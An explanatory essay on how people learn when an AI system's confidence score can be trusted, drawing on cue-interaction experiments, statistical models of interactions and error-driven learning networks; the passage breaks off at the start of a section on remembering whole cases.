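# Learning when an AI's confidence can be trusted: cue interactions and context-dependent reliability

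## What it means for one cue to change the worth of another

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, which represents the probability that the answer is correct. People use the score to decide which answers to accept and which to check. The same score can be a good guide for some kinds of case and a poor one for others, so to use it well, people must learn both how accuracy rises with confidence and how that rise differs between kinds of case. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning problem since at least the early 1970s, mostly with made-up medical diagnoses. They call what people must learn configural information or a cue interaction.

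In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, for example, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 language models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The tests ran in March and April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 29 of 250 applied questions (law, medicine, accounting and the like) and 41 of 250 formal reasoning questions wrong. Cacioli measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 when the separation is perfect and .5 when confidence does no better than chance. GPT-5.4's AUROC was .82 on the applied questions (95% interval .74 to .89) but .54 on formal reasoning (.45 to .63), so its stated confidence may have been no help in picking out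 the formal reasoning errors.

The general pattern is better supported than the results for any one model. Averaged over the 33 models, the AUROC was .75 on applied questions, .66 on natural science and just under .66 on formal reasoning, and applied questions ranked highest in all 500 resamplings of the items. But when Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's profile over the six subject groups in one half barely predicted its profile in the other (a median correlation of about .16). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has an even wider gap than GPT-5.4, with .89 on applied questions and .49 on science, but the science figure is based on seven errors. All these results come from one test and one way of asking for confidence.

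The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific values shown. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A system that showed 60% confidence on every correct answer and 59% on every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

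### Cues, criteria and the learning task

A cue is a piece of information a person can observe and use to predict something, such as a symptom or a confidence score. The criterion is what the person is trying to predict, here usually whether the AI's answer is correct. A cue's validity is how strongly it predicts the criterion, and its utilization is how strongly a person's responses depend on it. Researchers measure validity and utilization on the same scale so they can compare them. One early study with ninth-grade students, summarised in an annotated bibliography from the Brunswik Society (2022), measured validity as the correlation between cue and criterion, and utilization as the correlation between cue and response.

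The usual experiment is called multiple-cue probability learning. As Little and Lewandowsky (2012) describe it in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, participants see several cues, each of which predicts an outcome with some probability, usually less than certain. A cue may take a few separate values, often two, or vary continuously, like the length of a bar. Edgell, Harbison and colleagues ran a typical version, reported in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*. A patient's symptoms appeared on a screen, the participant pressed a button for one of two strains of flu, and the correct diagnosis appeared a fraction of a second later. This was repeated for 400 patients. Participants were warned in the instructions that patients with the same symptoms might not have the same flu.

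Outcome feedback means being told the correct answer after each judgment, with no explanation. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, compared it with periodic messages that gave participants their percentage of correct responses, the validities of the cues, or their own use of the cues. People who work with an AI system get outcome feedback when they find out which of its answers were right, though it is often late and incomplete.

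### Four cells

Edgell and colleagues define configural information as the situation in which the value of one cue affects the validity of another. Their example with two flu strains carries over directly to confidence scores. Suppose an AI system shows either high or low confidence, and its cases come in two types that the user can tell apart. All four combinations are equally common. These are the probabilities that the AI's answer is correct:

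| | Type A | Type B | Both types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | .9 | .5 | .7 |
| Low confidence | .1 | .5 | .3 |
| Both levels together | .5 | .5 | .5 |

The example uses a system that is right half the time, which is unrealistically low for a commercial product, because it keeps the arithmetic symmetrical. The confidence score is very informative for type A cases but tells the user nothing about type B cases. A user who ignores type sees only the right-hand column, where the score looks moderately useful, with 70% accuracy when it is high and 30% when it is low. Those figures don't describe either type.

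The case type here is the modifier, the cue whose value changes the validity of another. To measure how much information lies in each cue and how much in their combination, Edgell and colleagues borrow the linear model of analysis of variance, which splits every cell into a sum:

P(correct) = mean + confidence term + type term + interaction term

The AI's mean accuracy is .5. The confidence term adds .2 when confidence is high and subtracts .2 when it is low, because accuracy ignoring type is .7 at high confidence and .3 at low. The type term is 0, since the AI is right on half of each type. Together, the mean and these two terms predict .7 and .3 for both types. The interaction term accounts for the difference between types by adding .2 in the cells "high, type A" and "low, type B" and subtracting .2 in the other two. High confidence on type A therefore gives .5 + .2 + 0 + .2 = .9, and high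 confidence on type B gives .5 + .2 + 0 − .2 = .5. The weights of the confidence, type and interaction terms can each range from 0 (no validity) to .5 (complete dependence).

The zero for type means that type by itself has no validity. It is useful only because it changes how the confidence score relates to whether the AI is right. Someone who kept a record of how often the AI was right on each type would find 50% for both, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that type did not matter.

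The same arithmetic converts a person's responses into utilization weights. For example, a person might call the AI correct on 80% of high-confidence and 20% of low-confidence cases of type A, and on 70% and 30% of those of type B. Their confidence weight would be .25, slightly higher than the environment's, and their interaction weight would be .05, a quarter of the environment's.

A low interaction weight does not always hurt performance, though. If the task is only to call each answer right or wrong, a person who always follows confidence succeeds on 90% of type A and 50% of type B, or 70% overall. Someone who knows that confidence is uninformative on type B also gets 70%, because nothing they can see predicts the outcome there. Knowing this helps when the person has another option, such as checking an answer by hand. Suppose an answer is worth accepting only if it is at least 60% likely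 to be correct. A person who thinks every high-confidence answer is 70% likely to be correct accepts them all, even though half are type B and only 50% likely to be correct. A person who knows the accuracy in each of the four cells accepts high-confidence answers on type A and checks type B.

### Weakening, cancelling, reversing

A modifier can weaken a cue, cancel it or reverse its meaning. With type A held at .9 and .1, and the four combinations still equally common:

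| Effect of type B on the score | Type B, high / low | Ignoring type, high / low | Confidence term | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens it | .7 / .3 | .8 / .2 | .3 | .1 |
| Cancels it | .5 / .5 | .7 / .3 | .2 | .2 |
| Reverses it | .1 / .9 | .5 / .5 | 0 | .4 |

The confidence term is the average of the score's validity in the two types, and the interaction term is half the difference. In the reversed case, the average is zero. A user who ignored type would find the score useless, but a user who considered type could use it to predict correctness nine times out of ten. *Stimulus coding in human associative learning* (Melchers, Shanks and Lachnit, 2008) calls problems of this kind configural discriminations, in which what a combination of cues signifies is inconsistent with what its parts signify.

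Reversals are rare in most fields, but they do happen. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a British cohort in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk among obese women. For AI confidence, the clearest example is in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. When a classifier predicted hair colour in CelebA, a set of photographs, raising the threshold improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst, because its more confident answers in that group were wrong more often.

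A user could not have acted on this reversal, because Jones and colleagues defined their groups by gender and true hair colour, and the classifier was supposed to determine the hair colour. A modifier is useful to a user only if they can see it before they know the answer. Here, "unreliable subgroup" means a group of cases that can be described by visible features and in which the score is worth less than elsewhere.

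Whether averaging over types is a mistake also depends on whether the user can see the type. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with a much lower risk of Parkinson's disease in men (a relative risk of 0.34) and no clear change in women (1.09), and they call the average over both sexes meaningless. That seems right for someone who wants to know what coffee does. For a user who cannot tell type A from type B, however, .7 and .3 are the correct probabilities, and they become wrong only when the user can see the type.

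### Patterns easily taken for an interaction

Case type can affect accuracy a good deal without changing what the confidence score is worth. Suppose accuracy on type A is .8 at high confidence and .4 at low confidence, and accuracy on type B is .6 and .2. Accuracy is .2 lower on type B at either confidence level, and .4 higher at high confidence than at low confidence for either type. Type is then a second additive cue, so a user can learn the two cues separately and add their effects.

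A curved relation between confidence and accuracy involves only one cue, but it can look like an interaction with case type. Accuracy might hardly change between 50% and 80% confidence and then climb steeply. Ten more points of confidence would then signal a larger gain in accuracy above 80% than below it, whatever the case type. If type A cases mostly score above 80% and type B cases mostly score below, confidence will look informative on A and useless on B. The only way to tell this from a real interaction is to compare the types at the same confidence levels.

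Correlated cues cause a different confusion. Two cues are correlated when their values tend to go together, whether or not either changes the other's validity. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of type A and 40% of type B whatever its confidence score, and shows high confidence on 80% of type A and 20% of type B. With equal numbers of each type, a user who looks only at the score finds 72% accuracy at high confidence and 48% at low. The score seems to have some validity, but only because high scores are more common on type A, where the AI is right more often.

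In practice, confidence scores run lower for some groups of cases than for others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify images by matching them to text. They set a single threshold at which each model would answer about 80% of images, and measured how far the least-answered group fell short of the overall rate. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, the shortfall was 13 to 22 percentage points when the confidence score was the top class's lead over the runner-up, and 4 to 6 points when it was the top class's raw strength. They prove that groups have equal answering rates at every threshold exactly when the score is independent of the group, so the shortfall reflects a correlation between score and group. That correlation can occur with or without an interaction.

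### Less trust, or less information

Real confidence scores take more than two values, so the two-by-two table needs a continuous version. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at .5, about 2.2 at .9 and about −2.2 at .1. A simple model of how accuracy depends on confidence is then

logit P(correct) = b + w · logit(confidence)

with b and w allowed to differ by case type. If b = 0 and w = 1, the score can be taken at face value. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use the same equation for a person's beliefs about an AI, calling b baseline trust and w confidence sensitivity. They fit it to learners who saw only one kind of case, so for them a single pair of values covers everything at any one time.

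A lower b for one type means that the type deserves less trust at every score. A different w means that the score carries different information for that type. If "high" and "low" in the four-cell example stand for displayed scores of .9 and .1, type A has b = 0 and w = 1, and type B has b = 0 and w = 0, so the interaction is entirely in w. Weakening the score to .7 and .3 gives a w of about .39, and reversing it gives a w of −1.

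Bayes' rule partly justifies this division. The log-odds that an answer is correct, given its score, equal the log-odds before seeing the score plus a term for how much more often correct answers get that score than wrong ones do. If the AI is right less often on type B, but its correct answers and its errors each get the same spread of scores as on type A, only b changes. The same holds if the AI overstates the log-odds of every type B answer by a fixed amount. For w to change, the relation between score and correctness has to become steeper, flatter or inverted.

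GPT-5.4's low AUROC on formal reasoning could reflect a smaller w, or it could reflect confidence that barely varies between answers. AUROC falls in the second case even if the small differences that remain are as informative as before. In both cases, confidence does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The scale on which effects add

If a type has w = 1 and b lowered by 1.5, an answer shown with confidence .90 is correct with probability .67, and one shown with .60 is correct with probability .25. Both have dropped by 1.5 in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. The drops in probability are unequal, however, at .23 and .35. The difference in accuracy between answers shown with .60 and .90 has therefore grown from 30 to 42 percentage points, and by the arithmetic of the four-cell table, type has changed the validity of confidence. Both descriptions are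 correct, because whether cues interact depends on the scale on which one expects their effects to add.

Statisticians call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it disappear. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this with 1,000 simulated observations, where the interaction is significant for the raw outcome but disappears when the outcome is in logarithms. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that when psychologists measure response probabilities, their conclusions depend on how the measured probability maps onto the mental quantity they want to study. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits this insight and gives concrete examples of how it keeps experimenters from drawing wrong conclusions.

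The four-cell interaction is not removable. Moving from low to high confidence makes no difference on type B and a large difference on type A, and no order-preserving rescaling of the probabilities can make those two differences equal. The weakened version (.9 and .1 against .7 and .3) is not removable either, because the span from .1 to .9 contains the span from .3 to .7 and stays longer under any such rescaling. A difference in w can still be removable over part of the range if the two types' curves never meet among the scores the system shows.

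The choice of scale also has practical consequences. Berrington de González and Cox describe a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221 expected from multiplying the two effects and somewhat above the 31 expected from adding the excess risks. The investigators cared about the additive scale because the absolute numbers of cases mattered for deciding whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. Similarly, the decision to accept an AI's answer depends on the probability that the answer is correct, but log-odds are the better scale for asking what the person making that decision has to learn.

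### What a user would have to learn

If type B differs only in b, a user who already knows how the score works on type A needs to learn only one more thing, and can get it from a running count of how often the AI is right on type B. Applying it may be harder. Someone who notices that answers shown at .90 are right only 67% of the time, and so subtracts 23 points from every score, will expect 37% accuracy at a displayed .60, when the true figure is 25%. Li and Steyvers assume that people adjust in log-odds, following earlier work on how people distort probabilities. A person who thinks in percentage points would face an interaction even here, because the number of points to subtract depends on the displayed score.

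If the types differ in w, tallying accuracy by one cue at a time is not enough. Suppose a second AI system is right 70% of the time at high confidence and 30% at low, on both types. Tallying accuracy by confidence alone would give the same figures for this system as for the one in the four-cell table, and so would tallying by type alone. To tell the two systems apart, a user has to compare high and low confidence within a type, which means dividing the same experience among four cells.

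The two kinds of difference also call for different responses from the user. Suppose a user accepts an answer only when it is 90% likely to be correct. With w = 1 and b lowered by 1.5, the user can raise the threshold for displayed confidence from .90 to about .98. With b = 0 and w = 0, no threshold works, because an answer shown at .99 is no more likely to be correct than one shown at .60. The user then has to check type B cases some other way.

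## Whether people learn cue interactions from feedback

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl suggested that people making judgments might consider how pieces of information combine, and that this could be one reason an expert might do better than a mechanical formula. According to Edgell and colleagues, researchers then looked for experts who judged this way, an effort Lewis Goldberg named "the search for configural judges" in 1968. The search had mixed success with real experts but much more success in the laboratory, where students with no background knowledge learned an invented environment from outcome feedback.

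This question is hard to study in experts because a researcher can't easily tell which interactions their cases contain. If an additive formula fits a doctor's judgments, the doctor may be unable to use interactions, or the cases may have few worth using. Laboratory studies had a similar problem, according to a 1969 study by Berndt Brehmer that is summarised in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999). Brehmer argued that people had seemed to combine information only by adding it up because psychologists had given them only additive tasks. When he gave 40 undergraduates a task with configural relations, the students learned those relations.

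### Two or three cues with two values each

Edgell and Castellan provided the basic demonstration in 1973, in three experiments with 198 undergraduates that used two cues with two values each. Holzworth reports that people learned to use the combination of cues both when only the combination was informative and when one or both single cues were informative too. An AI's confidence score that works on one type of case and fails on another is an example of the second situation, because the score has some validity on average and combining it with the type of case adds information.

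Edgell reanalyzed these data in 1978 by converting the responses into utilization weights. He found that participants had used the combination in the right direction. They had also used the informative single cues, and how much they did so did not depend on how much they used the combination. After a new experiment with 145 students, he concluded that people respond partly to single cues and partly to whole patterns. If that holds for confidence scores, a user could have a good sense of how reliable the score is on average without knowing where it fails.

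In 1980 Edgell moved to three cues, with 176 students. The students used patterns of two cues and of all three, but they gave more weight to the simpler patterns and to patterns that included an informative single cue. They still gave single cues more weight than patterns. From this line of work, Edgell and colleagues conclude that people give an interaction less weight than a single cue of the same validity, a finding they credit to Edgell's 1993 review chapter, and that the weight drops further as the environment gets more complex.

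Even irrelevant cues make an environment harder to learn. In another study from Holzworth's bibliography, Castellan gave 595 undergraduates 400 trials with one informative cue and a varying number of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant cues hurt performance throughout, though less as the trials went on, and they hurt it most when the informative cue was only moderately valid. Real cases also have many visible features unrelated to whether an AI is right.

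In a 1973 dissertation by Warren Thorngate, participants predicted how four types of people (married or single, male or female) would answer a yes-or-no question. They learned at almost the same rate whether the answers depended only on one characteristic or only on the interaction between the two. But they learned the interaction more slowly when the answers also depended on one characteristic. So interactions may not be hard to learn in themselves, but they seem to become harder when a single cue already gives a fairly good answer, as a confidence score normally does.

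An experiment by Stockburger and Erickson suggests the same thing. They showed 32 undergraduates patterns of four two-valued features. For half of the students, only the whole pattern predicted the outcome. The others could use single features or combinations of them, and did better, but they seem to have relied mainly on the single most valid feature, or perhaps on the best two together.

### Numerical cues

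A confidence score is usually a number, so experiments with numerical or continuous cues are in one way closer to the AI case. The general result is similar, and people need many trials to learn the interaction. Summers, Summers and Karkau showed undergraduates slides of simulated blood cells and asked them to predict each cell's age from two visible properties. For some participants the two properties multiplied, so a given change in one mattered more when the other was large. Participants at first made predictions as if the relation were linear, but over 640 trials they came to follow the relation they were shown.

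In 1980, Mellers trained 94 people to predict a number from two numerical cues. They became accurate much sooner when the cues' effects added together than when the relation was non-additive or curved, but their predictions eventually followed those relations too. According to Holzworth's summary, Mellers took care to separate non-additivity from curvature, which is easily mistaken for an interaction.

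There is at least one exception. In a 1974 experiment by Norman, 40 undergraduates had to reproduce a weighted average of two movements and discover the rule that set the weights. Two of the four possible rules gave extra weight to either the first movement or the second. The other two gave it to either the longer or the shorter, so each movement's weight depended on how it compared with the other. Participants learned the longer-or-shorter rules slightly faster. However, on every trial they named one of the four rules as their best guess, so they were choosing from a short list. Someone using an AI system has no such list, and may never consider that the type of case changes how reliable the AI's confidence score is.

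In another study, Brehmer had 96 high school students learn two prediction tasks at once, each with one cue, where the cues could differ in validity. If each type of case counts as a separate task, a user faces the same problem when an AI's confidence is more informative for one type than for another. The students learned to respond differently in the two tasks, but the differences were smaller than when they learned the same tasks one at a time. The weak cue interfered with learning the strong one more than the reverse. Applying this to AI is an inference, but it would mean that exposure to a subgroup of cases where the confidence score is unreliable makes people underuse the score where it is informative.

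### A cue that shows which other cue to use

The most detailed figures come from three experiments by Edgell and colleagues. The source is an undated manuscript on a University of Louisville web page, so it may not have been peer reviewed. All three used the flu task described earlier. Participants saw the 400 patients in blocks of 80, and each block matched the intended probabilities exactly. Edgell and colleagues analysed only the last block, by which time the learning curves had levelled off.

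The 181 students in the first experiment saw the symptoms as a single figure on a screen, which was red or blue, a circle or a triangle, and larger or smaller. In one condition, colour predicted the flu strain with probabilities of .9 and .1 for figures of one size and was uninformative for figures of the other size. Shape was irrelevant. A second condition swapped the roles of colour and shape. In both conditions, one cue modified one other cue, as in the four-cell AI example.

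In the remaining condition, size was what the manuscript calls a configural indicator, a cue that shows which of two other cues is relevant. For one size, colour was .9/.1 and shape was uninformative, and for the other size, colour and shape swapped roles. Edgell and colleagues expected this to be easier, even though it is more complex, because they thought such arrangements were more common in life. For example, one symptom may lead a doctor to order one test and not another.

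Every informative cue and every informative interaction in the experiment had a validity of .2. When size modified only colour, participants' average weights were .21 for colour and .04 for the interaction. When size modified only shape, they were .11 for shape and .07 for the interaction. With the configural indicator, the average weights were .16 each for colour and shape and .11 for each interaction. The interaction weight was reliably higher with the indicator than when size modified only colour (p < .001) or only shape (p = .038).

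The second experiment tested whether size was a special case. Edgell and colleagues had 407 students learn tasks in which colour, shape or size was the modifier. Interaction weights ranged from .05 to .09 when the modifier affected one other cue and from .10 to .15 when it indicated which of two cues to use. The weights were higher for the indicator in all six comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was .12 against .09, a comparison that had gone the same way in the first experiment.

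In every condition of both experiments, participants gave the interaction less weight than the cue it modified. They gave it roughly 60% to 80% as much weight when there was an indicator, and between a fifth and two thirds as much when there wasn't.

In the third experiment, with 96 students, Edgell and colleagues kept the probabilities the same but replaced the figures with separate symptoms: a stuffy or runny nose, diarrhoea or constipation, and fever or chills. The interaction weights fell to between .00 and .03, and the configural indicator no longer helped.

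### From weights to behaviour

A participant with weights of .21 and .04 would answer as colour suggested on 75% of patients where colour was informative (.5 + .21 + .04) and on 67% where it was uninformative (.5 + .21 − .04). The table gives the equivalent percentages for the other conditions. Its first row shows someone whose choices follow the true probabilities exactly.

| Condition | Cue weight | Interaction weight | Follows cue where it is informative | Follows cue where it is worthless |
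|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | .20 | .20 | 90% | 50% |
| Figures: size modifies colour | .21 | .04 | 75% | 67% |
| Figures: size modifies shape | .11 | .07 | 68% | 54% |
| Figures: size shows whether to use colour or shape | .16 | .11 | 77% | 55% |
| Symptoms: fever or chills modifies nose | .08 | .00 | 58% | 58% |
| Symptoms: fever or chills modifies bowels | .13 | .03 | 66% | 60% |

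If people used an AI's confidence score the way these students used colour, they would rely on it almost as much for the type of case where it is useless as for the type where it works. Students in the indicator condition distinguished much more clearly between cases where colour was useful and cases where it was not, but the difference was 22 percentage points, only about half the true difference of 40.

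All of these results are group averages. An average interaction weight of .04 could mean that nearly everyone adjusted a little, or that one student in five learned the interaction fully and the rest missed it. The manuscript's averages do not distinguish these two cases, which would call for different remedies in AI use.

### Knowing an interaction without showing it

Comparing utilization with validity assumes that people match probabilities. If patients with certain symptoms have flu 1 with a probability of .9, a person who matches probabilities says "flu 1" for 90% of these patients and is correct for 82% of them. Always choosing the likelier answer, which is called maximizing, would be correct for 90%.

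In *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, another manuscript from the same group, Edgell, Neace and colleagues say that response rates typically level off near the environment's probabilities. This is the reason for putting response rates and probabilities on one scale, but the match is only approximate. Holzworth summarises a study by Mats Björkman in which 50 students were given a single cue. Their average responses were above the cue's validity when it was high and below it when it was low. Individual students ranged between matching and maximizing.

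The comparison can be misleading for someone who maximizes. In the condition where size modifies colour, a person who always follows colour where it is informative and guesses elsewhere gets weights of .25 and .25, both above the validities. Another person with the same knowledge could follow colour everywhere, which gives weights of .50 and .00 but, as in the four-cell example, the same 70% accuracy. A person with an interaction weight of zero may therefore still know about the interaction.

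The configural indicator may have helped because using it allowed students to get more answers right. By the same arithmetic, when size modified only one cue, learning the interaction could not raise anyone's best possible score above 70%. In the indicator condition, people who ignored size could get at most 70% right, while those who used it could reach 90%. Edgell and colleagues suggest instead that students used the interaction more because indicators are common in life. Their design can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of condition always differed in how much the interaction could improve scores.

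This also makes the indicator condition the better evidence that people underuse interactions. Someone who had learned everything in that condition would weight cues and interactions equally, whether they matched or maximized, and giving the interactions less weight would lower their accuracy. The students still gave the interactions .11 and the cues .16. Their weights imply that they were right on about 72% of patients, compared with about 60% with the written symptoms, when 90% was possible in both conditions. A higher payoff was clearly not enough by itself to get students to use the interactions fully.

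The simpler conditions probably underestimate how well people would learn when to trust an AI's confidence if they had something to gain from learning it. The students had to name one of two strains for every patient, whereas an AI user can often check an answer by hand. The type of case might also work like the configural indicator, showing whether to go by the AI's confidence or by one's own judgment. People might learn that more readily than they learn that the score is worthless for some cases. Both points are inferences from the structure of the tasks, since nobody in these experiments was judging an AI.

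### How much depends on appearance

People's use of a cue also depends on what it looks like, even after hundreds of trials. In their manuscript on salience, Edgell and colleagues had 118 students diagnose disease X or disease O from the same coloured figures. Two of the three features were informative in each condition, with validities of .2, and their effects added up, so there was no interaction to learn. The weights students gave the features still ranged from .06 for size to .16 for colour. In an earlier study, the three features were equally easy to use when only one of them mattered.

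They then repeated the experiment with 121 students and swapped the diseases, so that a circle pointed to disease X instead of disease O. The weight on shape dropped from .15 to .04 in one condition and from .13 to .03 in another, while the weights on colour and size hardly changed. Apparently the circle's resemblance to the letter O had helped considerably in the earlier experiment.

These results make a single interaction weight hard to interpret. People often give an ordinary cue with a validity of .2 a weight below .2, so underweighting is not specific to interactions. When an interaction gets a weight of .04 and a cue gets .21, some of the difference could come from how noticeable the features are. Comparing conditions with and without a configural indicator is safer because both used the same figures.

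Edgell and colleagues proposed in 1992 that people give less weight to less noticeable cues because they misremember them. If someone recalls a red figure as blue, colour will seem less valid than it is. In support, they found that people relied least on the cues they remembered worst. Later work by Kruschke and Johansen contradicted this explanation, so it remains in dispute. If it is even partly right, people should underestimate interactions more than single cues, because they have to remember both values correctly. If people misremember each of two cues independently in 10% of cases, each cue will seem 80% as valid as it is, and their interaction 64%.

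### One object or several

The interaction weights collapsed when the symptoms were written, which suggests that people need to see the cues as parts of one thing. Edgell and colleagues consider this well established. Citing Edgell and Morrissey (1992), *Separable and unitary stimuli in nonmetric multiple-cue probability learning*, they write that cues forming a "unitary whole" help people use configural information much more than separate cues do. A coloured shape is unitary in this sense, unlike three symptoms written as separate phrases.

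Edgell and Morrissey found a more limited effect. They compared the two kinds of display in two environments. In one, two single cues and configural information were informative, and the type of display made no difference. In the other, which people find harder, one cue was informative alone and the other two were informative as a pattern. There, the unitary display led people to use the pattern more, without changing how much they used the single cue. Both statements can therefore be true if unitary displays help only in harder environments. Edgell and colleagues consider the environments in their three experiments more complex than either of these, which fits with the poor results for separate symptoms there.

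Two features together sometimes create a new one that people can see directly, as two lines can make a corner. A person could then learn about corners as a single cue, without combining anything. Edgell and Morrissey also ruled out this simpler explanation, because they got their effect without such an emergent feature.

Separation may not explain all of the collapse. The students who saw symptoms were a different group from those who saw figures, and people have beliefs about how fever relates to flu but not about how red triangles do. Participants also made little use of the nose symptom even as a single cue (.06 to .08). The bowel symptom is better evidence, because participants used it about as much as many of the features of the figures (.13 to .15), yet its interaction still got only .03.

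### A score beside the case

A confidence score usually appears as a number or a bar next to the AI's answer, while the user works out the type of case from its content, so the two are separate cues in the sense used in these experiments. If the results with written symptoms apply here, users would hardly adjust how they use the score to the type of case, even after hundreds of cases with immediate feedback. This is a plausible guess, but it is uncertain for several reasons.

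The effect of displaying the cues separately depended on the environment. AI systems are often less accurate on the types of case where their confidence is less informative. When that happens, the confidence score, the type of case and the combination of the two are all informative. This resembles the environment in which Edgell and Morrissey found no difference between separate and unitary displays. The laboratory results do not show which of their two environments a given AI system is closer to, or whether moving the score onto the case itself would help.

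Familiar labels could help or hinder learning. In a 1981 dissertation, Colin Camerer had people learn interactions in which one cue reverses the meaning of another. According to Holzworth's summary, they learned the interactions but applied them so inconsistently that their accuracy suffered. Holzworth also reports that the cue labels, and the beliefs that came with them, were crucial to this learning. A user who can think of a reason for an AI to be overconfident about handwritten documents, for example, has an advantage over someone learning from abstract cues such as red triangles.

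But labels can also make people's predictions worse. In a 1971 study, Miller asked clinicians, statisticians and students to predict examination results from three cues, and told everyone how strongly each cue was related to the result. People did worse when false labels made those relations look illogical, and only the statisticians were unaffected. The label "confidence" implies that a high number means the AI is more likely to be right, so users may find it hard to accept that, for one type of case, the number is unrelated to accuracy.

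Finally, the eight patterns in Edgell's flu task came up equally often, but an unreliable subgroup may be a small share of the cases a user sees. In a 1972 experiment with 144 undergraduates, Bauer varied how often cues appeared. The students underestimated the validity of the rarer cue and overestimated the validity of the more common one. When they could bet on an outcome, they tended to choose the common cue regardless of which cue was more valid. They were learning about single cues, whereas someone learning about a rare type of case would have to split even fewer examples between high and low confidence.

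## How a learner could acquire an interaction

A learner could acquire an interaction from feedback by adjusting a weight for each combination of cues, remembering individual cases, trying out one source of information at a time, or keeping separate rules for separate types of case. These mechanisms can produce similar behaviour on familiar cases but quite different behaviour on new ones. The four-cell example is small enough to work through each mechanism by hand. In it, the AI is right on 90% of type A cases when its confidence is high and 10% when it is low, and on half of type B cases whether its confidence is high or low.

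### Adjusting one cue at a time

In error-driven learning, the learner makes a prediction, sees the outcome, and changes the weight of each cue in proportion to the error. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Widrow and Hoff's "delta rule" and describes Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 conditioning model as a version of that rule. Li and Steyvers used a rule of this kind to model how people learn about an AI's confidence.

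Gluck, Bower and Hee (1989), in *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning*, write the change in the weight of cue i after each trial as

Δwᵢ = β aᵢ (λ − Σ wⱼaⱼ)

λ is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong), and aᵢ is the value of cue i on that trial. The sum is the learner's prediction, so the term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate β is around .01 in most simulations.

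In the four-cell example, let confidence be +1 when high and −1 when low, and let type be +1 for A and −1 for B. A constant input of 1 lets the learner pick up the AI's average accuracy. All weights start at 0, and β is .1 to make the changes easy to see. Suppose the AI gets a high-confidence type A case right. The learner predicted 0, so the error is 1 and all three weights rise to .1. The AI then gets a high-confidence type B case wrong. The learner predicted .1 + .1 − .1 = .1, so the error is −.1. The constant and confidence weights fall to .09, while the type weight rises to .11 because its input was negative.

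Over many cases the weights settle around .5 for the constant, .2 for confidence and 0 for type. The prediction is then .5 + .2 × confidence, or .7 at high confidence and .3 at low, for both types. This is wrong in every cell, but the errors cancel:

| Cell | True accuracy | Prediction | Error | Push on confidence weight | Push on type weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, type A | .9 | .7 | +.2 | +.2 | +.2 |
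| High, type B | .5 | .7 | −.2 | −.2 | +.2 |
| Low, type A | .1 | .3 | −.2 | +.2 | −.2 |
| Low, type B | .5 | .3 | +.2 | −.2 | −.2 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each push is the error multiplied by the cue's value. Since the four cells are equally common, the average push on every weight is zero and learning stops. No other set of weights would remove the errors, because adding up cues gives both types the same gap between high and low confidence, and the true gaps are .8 and 0.

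### Adding a unit for the combination

Gluck and colleagues kept the learning rule but gave their network an input for each pair of features as well as one for each feature. In the four-cell example, the extra input can be the product of the other two, which is +1 for "high, type A" and "low, type B" and −1 for the other two cells. The remaining errors in the table have the same signs, so learning from any cell raises the new weight until it reaches .2. The predictions are then .9, .5, .1 and .5, as they should be. Individual answers still produce errors, but these average to zero in each cell.

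How quickly a learner acquires the interaction depends on how the cues are coded. With the +1 and −1 coding, the confidence and interaction weights grow at the same rate. Gluck and colleagues instead used a separate on/off unit for each value and each pair of values. Every high-confidence case trains the "high" unit, but only high-confidence cases of type B train the "high, type B" unit. By a short calculation, each case closes a fraction .75β of the remaining gap between the confidence effect and its final value, and .25β of the gap for the interaction. With β at .01, the average weights would be .11 for confidence and .04 for the interaction after 100 cases, and .19 and .13 after 400.

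This gives a simple reason why people use a cue before they use its interactions, but it does not explain how much they use the interactions in the end. In the flu experiments, the learning curves had levelled off by the last of the 400 trials, with interaction weights as low as .04, whereas a slow learner of this kind would still have been improving.

The number of units also grows quickly as cues are added. Ten cues form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. If each cue has two values and each combination of values gets its own unit, the pairs need 180 units and the full set needs 59,028. Gluck and colleagues allowed only pairs because the full set soon becomes unwieldy. An AI user who already suspects that another cue changes how much the confidence score can be trusted has far fewer pairs to check, because only nine of the 45 include confidence.

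They tested the idea on an experiment by Medin and Schwanenflugel, in which two groups of college students each sorted six patterns of four features into two categories. Only one group's task could be solved by adding up the features, yet the students found the other task easier. A network with only single features never fully learned that other task. A network with pairs of features learned it faster than the additive task, as the students had. A network with single features and complete patterns, but no pairs, got the order of difficulty wrong. At least in this experiment, storing complete patterns alongside single features was not enough to explain the students' results.

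### Remembering whole cases

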